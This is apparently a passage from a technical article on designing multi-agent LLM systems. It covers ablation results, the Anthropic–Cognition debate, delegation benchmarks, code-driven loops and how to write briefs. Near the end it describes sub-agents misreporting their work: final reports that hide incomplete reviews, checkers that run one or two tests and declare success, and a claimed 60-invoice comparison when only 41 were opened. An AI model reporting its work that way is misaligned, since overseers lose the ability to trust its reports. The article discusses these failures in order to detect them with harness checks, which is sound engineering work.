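Raw web pages, failed searches and intermediate reasoning stay out of the planner's window. Before the executor writes its message, the harness strips menus, duplicated passages and irrelevant snippets from the tool results, but keeps names, dates, numbers and sources. The fields for gaps and assumptions are useful because a plain summary could easily leave that information out.

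An ablation removed one part of the system at a time. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Version | BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSeek-V4 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.0 | 32.0 |
| Without isolated reasoning | 58.0 | 13.4 |
| Without memory management | 54.0 | 13.4 |

Removing isolated reasoning lowered the score by 5.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult searches, and by 18.6 on GAIA. The two benchmarks were run with different models, so we can't tell whether the larger drop on GAIA comes from its tasks or from the weaker model. The BrowseComp-Plus drop is about eight of 150 questions and could be partly chance. The GAIA drop is too large for that, but removing memory management lowered the score just as much, so separate windows evidently weren't enough without a good record of progress. The executor kept its own window in every version,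 so the ablation measures the benefit of isolating analysis, not of isolating tool use.

Compared with an ordinary single-window agent, the design raised DeepSeek-V4's score on the hardest BrowseComp-Plus questions from 14% to 30% but lowered its score on easy ones from 94% to 90%. With Qwen3-32B, it lowered the average score on the benchmark from 32.0% to 25.3%, perhaps because the smaller model was worse at following the message format.

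### The dispute between Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice about multi-agent systems a day apart. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against building them.

In Yan's example, two sub-agents build a copy of Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first misunderstands and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both the original request might prevent the misunderstanding, but they could still choose clashing visual styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan concludes that agents should share their full histories, and that every action contains unstated decisions which can conflict with those of another agent. The safest design is therefore a single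 agent, with a model that compresses its history if the job is very long.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that starts several sub-agents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In one example, the task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system succeeded by dividing the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

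That comparison didn't control for computation. Anthropic reports that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% improvement may therefore come more from extra searching than from clean context windows.

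The two posts also disagreed less than their titles suggest. Yan approved of sub-agents that only answer a question, because their searches stay out of the main history. Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel, and that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for work with many dependencies.

Since then, the two positions have moved closer together. In January 2026, Anthropic advised builders to start with one agent and add others only to protect the context, work in parallel or specialise. It also advised dividing work by the information it needs, not by type of work. An agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests too, since its context already contains the reasons behind the code. In one experiment with separate planners, programmers, testers and reviewers, the agents used more tokens for coordination than for the work itself.

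By April, Cognition was using several agents in its own product. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against letting many agents write at once, but recommends designs where one agent writes and others advise. In Cognition's system, a reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each code change Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Yan reports that this works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's history, an exception to the earlier rule about sharing everything. The post gives no figures for a reviewer with that history, so the evidence for a clean window here is mostly Cognition's experience.

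Anthropic went further in October with *Building agents* (2026), which covers when to fold sub-agents back into the main agent. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the article recommends a single agent that loads skills and tools as it needs them. In customer projects, this often did better than a team of sub-agents and was usually cheaper, and one customer measured about double the speed. The article doesn't name the customers, and companies that asked for help may have had unusually bad designs. It describes problems such as overlapping sub-agents that different teams built without common standards. That fits the SkillsBench result, where sub-agents had no advantage until the skills specified their inputs and outputs.

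### Which work divides well

Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They tested two models on the same tasks in the same harness, Codex, either as a single agent or with one of four methods for delegating. Three methods came from earlier research, and the fourth, SAIGE, is their own. SAIGE starts a sub-agent only where it predicts that the subtask will connect to the rest of the work through a single result. Agents look up each other's results when they need them. The table shows scores out of 100.

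| Tasks | Model | One agent | Three earlier methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Command line | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a code repository | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Building a code repository | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
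| Research reports | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |
| Everyday tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

Every earlier method did worse than a single agent on both kinds of coding task, but most did better on research and everyday tasks. These results are close to what both companies had said in 2025, and the comparison used the same models and harness on each side. SAIGE never beat a single agent by more than half a point on coding, so its main benefit there was avoiding most of the drop in performance seen with earlier methods.

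A builder can apply the underlying idea without SAIGE by drawing each step as a point, with a line to every earlier step it depends on. If removing one line would split the drawing in two, the work divides cleanly there, and the line represents the result the sub-agent has to return. The invoice check can be separated this way because the sales report needs only the list of missing invoices. Two halves of a program that share data formats and function names are joined by many lines, so removing one would not separate them.

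Raising the limit on sub-agents improved SAIGE's results only up to a point. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on everyday tasks, it scored 62.5 with at most two sub-agents, 71.8 with at most four, and 64.0 with at most six. The six-agent limit also used almost twice as many tokens as the four-agent limit. Letting sub-agents start their own sub-agents lowered the score too. The researchers chose the limit of four after pilot tests, and the best number will probably differ for other work.

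How the main agent divides the work can matter more than whether it divides it at all. In one task from *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents built a server for running a language model and earned a simulated income from it. When the instructions required sub-agents, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per GPU-hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had rebuilt the server's engine. With sub-agents, it kept the original design, handed out small patches and gave the sub-agents no access to the GPUs. These seem to be single runs, so the amounts are uncertain, but the change of design explains GPT-6.1 Sol's drop well. When the instructions merely allowed sub-agents, neither model started any.

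Other models delegate often without a clear benefit. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, but its score changed by less than a point compared with a simpler harness. Grok 4.5, the only model with a statistically reliable gain, delegated in 69% of its runs.

Weaker models are also worse at delegating. *The Harness Effect* (2026) rated the reliability of delegation at 0.86 and 0.85 out of 1 for the two strongest models it tested, and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the fastest and cheapest ones. When *Trained Agentic Context Management* asked models to handle documents longer than their context windows, GPT-5.4 and two open models sometimes passed the whole original question to a sub-agent, which doesn't divide the work. Training can help. The trained model in *SearchSwarm* (2026) scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, compared with 43.4 for the base model. But the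 base model had no sub-agents or other way to manage its context, so training may not account for the whole gain.

### Letting ordinary code run the loop

A main agent that delegates still has to keep track of which subtasks it has finished. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose having an ordinary program do this instead. Their example is a report on eight web pages. If a model decides which page to fetch next, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or stop early. A program can go through the list with a three-line loop and call the model only to summarise each page.

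If a single agent processed 300 invoices of 3,000 tokens each, the invoices alone would fill 900,000 tokens of its context window. A program can instead make 300 separate model calls, each with one invoice and 1,000 tokens of instructions, and keep the list of finished invoices outside the model. Each call then has an input of about 4,000 tokens, and the inputs total about 1.2 million tokens because no call rereads an earlier invoice. This works because each invoice can be checked without the others. To find duplicates, the program would also have to compare the numbers extracted from the invoices, which it can do without a model.

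When the calls depend on one another, Qi and colleagues organise the context like nested functions in a program. A call has access to the full context of the call that started it, and of the one above that, but only to summaries of finished calls. They conclude that the length of the context depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on the number of steps, which isn't quite true because the summaries also take up space. A call that starts 300 others and keeps a 200-token summary of each collects 60,000 tokens, unless the program stores the summaries elsewhere.

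Their computer-use agent scored 86.8% on three groups of OSWorld tasks, using at most 15 steps. The best system on the public leaderboard scored 80.4% with up to 100 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model their agent uses, scored 72.1%. But other developers built the leaderboard systems with different harnesses, and a step in one may do more than a step in another. A controlled test would keep the model, tools and prompts the same and change only whether the program or the model chose the next step.

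The method suits work whose structure is known in advance, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't suit an investigation in which each step depends on what earlier steps find, because nobody can write the loop beforehand. And although a program guarantees that the model is given every invoice, the model may still read some of them incorrectly.

Claude Code has a compromise called dynamic workflows. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model writes a script for the task, and ordinary software runs it in the background. One script can run tens to hundreds of sub-agents, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The user can read the script beforehand and run it again later. But the model still decides the structure, so if it leaves a folder out of the script, the software will skip that folder on every run.

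### When a delegation fails

A brief can leave out something the sub-agent needs. In Anthropic's early research system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Yan reports a related problem at Cognition, where managing agents act as if their sub-agents had the same information they do.

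Suppose the main agent asks a sub-agent to finish the engineering report and send it to finance. If the brief doesn't mention that the user must read the report first, the sub-agent has no reason to wait. A safer brief for the sales report's December chart might contain:

- **Goal:** Make a bar chart of monthly revenue for the fourth quarter.
- **Inputs:** sales_q4.xlsx. December is $421,000, after the user's correction.
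- **Constraints:** Round to the nearest thousand dollars. Don't change the spreadsheet or send any emails.
- **Output:** The path of the chart, the cells used, and anything that didn't match the brief.
- **Limits:** Stop and report back if the file or the December figure is missing.

The harness can copy the constraints from the task's record so the main agent can't omit or reword them. It should also remove the email tool for this job so the sub-agent can't misuse it.

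Sub-agents can make conflicting decisions even when they all follow complete briefs. For example, one might write the sales figures in thousands while another draws the charts in millions. The main agent can settle such choices beforehand if it knows which ones will matter. When it can't tell, one agent should do all the writing. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) likewise recommends keeping interdependent changes to a single file in one context window.

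The main agent sees only a sub-agent's final message, so a confident mistake looks just like a correct answer. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed sets of documents. Half the runs required sub-agents and half prohibited them. With sub-agents, the models read more of the material, but when a review was incomplete, the final report was still misleading about it. A confidence score doesn't solve this. In the *HyMem* ablation on GAIA, the full system's average confidence was 0.82, but it answered only 32% of the questions correctly.

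The harness can check claims about coverage against its own log. If a sub-agent reports that it compared all 60 invoices but opened only 41, a script can detect the mismatch before the main agent uses the result. For other claims, the sub-agent should return evidence, such as the cell or sentence that supports each figure. A second sub-agent can check the work, but Anthropic warns that such checkers tend to run one or two tests and declare success. Their brief should include instructions to run the complete test suite and to try inputs that ought to fail.

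Sub-agents with separate windows also still share files, as in the collision over /tmp/t1. This matters more when they hand over their work through files, as Anthropic recommends for long results. Each sub-agent saves its result to a file and returns only the location, so details don't get lost as agents pass summaries along. But if two sub-agents both save to report.md, one will overwrite the other's work. The harness should give each one its own output folder. If they change existing code, each should also get its own worktree, which dynamic workflows offer as an option, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*. Overlapping edits can still make the merge fail.

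### Testing it on one's own tasks

A builder can test whether sub-agents help by running the same tasks with sub-agents required and with them prohibited. Letting the model decide wouldn't give a fair comparison, because it might delegate mainly on the harder tasks. The harness should record task success, the longest context window, the total tokens across all agents, and the number of model calls.

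A useful extra baseline is a single agent with the same total token budget as the group. If that agent does equally well when it can search for longer or try again, the gain comes from the extra computation rather than the separate windows. To test for interference, the builder can put an unfinished second task in the main agent's window and check whether that task's file names, figures or deadlines appear in the briefs. If they do, the main agent has mixed up the tasks before any sub-agent starts, and giving the sub-agent a cleaner window won't fix that.
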